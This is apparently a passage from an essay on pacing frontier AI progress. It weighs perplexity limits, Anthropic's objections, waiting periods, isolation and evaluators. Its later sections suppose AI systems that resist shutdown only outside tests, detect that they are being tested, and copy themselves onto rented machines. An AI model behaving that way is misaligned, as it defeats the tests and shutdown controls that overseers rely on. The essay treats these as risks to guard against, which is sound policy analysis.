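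OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests tracking progress by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and its perplexity measures how uncertain it was about the words that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so falling perplexity should track the underlying progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) agrees that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

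Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains them:

- Loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of general ability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
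- A company could train a model in a way that made its loss look worse without making it less able, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the cheating Kaplan has in mind. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

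Kaplan would also track a model's general ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last would be the most useful warning of an intelligence explosion, because it is closest to what determines whether feedback accelerates. It is also the hardest to measure, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret. A limit on training computation would be easier to check but might miss too many capable models. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

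### When a brake stores up a jump

A limit on perplexity could also cause the kind of jump it is meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would continue to discover better algorithms but couldn't use their full benefit under the limit. At the rate Alexander reported for recent years, methods become three times as effective every year, so after two years a ninefold improvement could be unused. A company could use all of it in its next training run if the limit ended or the company broke it, and so could a thief who stole the algorithms.

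Larsen and colleagues say almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. During a waiting period, models accumulate that are ready but not yet used for research, and a limit on research computation leaves chips that a company could switch back to research. They still support the limit on perplexity because the time it gains comes first, and people might never lift it or might lift it only gradually. This is reasonable if someone can enforce a gradual end. Otherwise, progress after the delay might be faster and less predictable than it would have been without the delay.

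### How well do the precautions carry over?

| Precaution | If a company makes a sudden advance | If AI evolves outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on replication | Slow the spread of the new system but don't prevent the advance | Slow the spread and reduce the number of new variants |
| Records of lineage | Show which models helped to build the new one | Help people find related copies, if anyone kept records |
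| Evolvability assessment | Can miss a very capable system that doesn't reproduce | Can give notice before anything dangerous evolves |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Slows feedback and leaves time for tests | Has no effect on programs that no company controls |
| Limit on perplexity | Misses advances made after pretraining | Might keep the most capable models from existing, but not from evolving |

Isolation helps in both cases. It kept Tierra's programs inside a simulated computer, and it would also help in testing a new model that turned out to be far more capable than expected. But it can fail through ordinary mistakes, such as the setup error that gave models extra access in AISI's test network. Signatures that a developer can revoke also help in both cases, but only on computers that refuse to run unsigned copies.

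Evaluators inside companies are also valuable whichever way AI develops, because they can see what the company's published scores leave out. They might notice that a single new technique had improved many abilities at once, or that an agent had begun to keep copies of itself. But they can't see what happens to a published model after strangers change it. To cover that gap, cloud computing providers would have to watch for programs that rent machines and copy themselves.

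Shutdown tests suit both scenarios less well than they seem to. In an evolving population, removing every program that resists shutdown during a test also favours programs that resist only outside it. Ofria's test similarly favoured programs that reproduced quickly only outside the test. A suddenly more capable model might detect that it is being tested. Developers should still run such tests, but they also need a way to cut off the computer without the program's cooperation.

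### Is gradual change safer?

Gradual change gives people more chances to correct mistakes. Suppose a regulator reviews AI every six months. In the steady example, it can hold 11 reviews before the ability reaches the critical level, and it can correct a mistake made in one review at the next. In the accelerating example, it can hold only three. The last is in month 18, when the ability is still below 2 per cent of the critical level, and by the next review the ability has reached that level. Amodei argues for slowing down for the same reason, since preventing harm takes time and some faults appear only when people use a system.

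But gradual change can make people less alarmed, because each new system looks much like the last. A company might block any model that misbehaves over 10 per cent more often than its predecessor. Twenty successive models, each misbehaving 9 per cent more often than the one before, would all pass, and the last would misbehave 5.6 times as often as the model the company started with. Meanwhile, the models could spread through offices and hospitals until removing them cost more than most organisations were willing to pay. A sudden jump in one laboratory might at least cause alarm while the system was still in one place.

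On balance, gradual change is still safer, because people can fix a bad standard of comparison but can't make up for the lack of time to prepare for a sudden breakthrough. The company could avoid its mistake by comparing every model with the original one. Amodei's waiting period needs a similar correction. A 60-day wait after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would have stretched a run of about two weeks to 13 years, so no company would accept that rule. But if the wait applied only when a system was significantly better than the version just before it, most of those rounds would not have triggered it. A workable rule would compare each version with the last one that had completed a wait.
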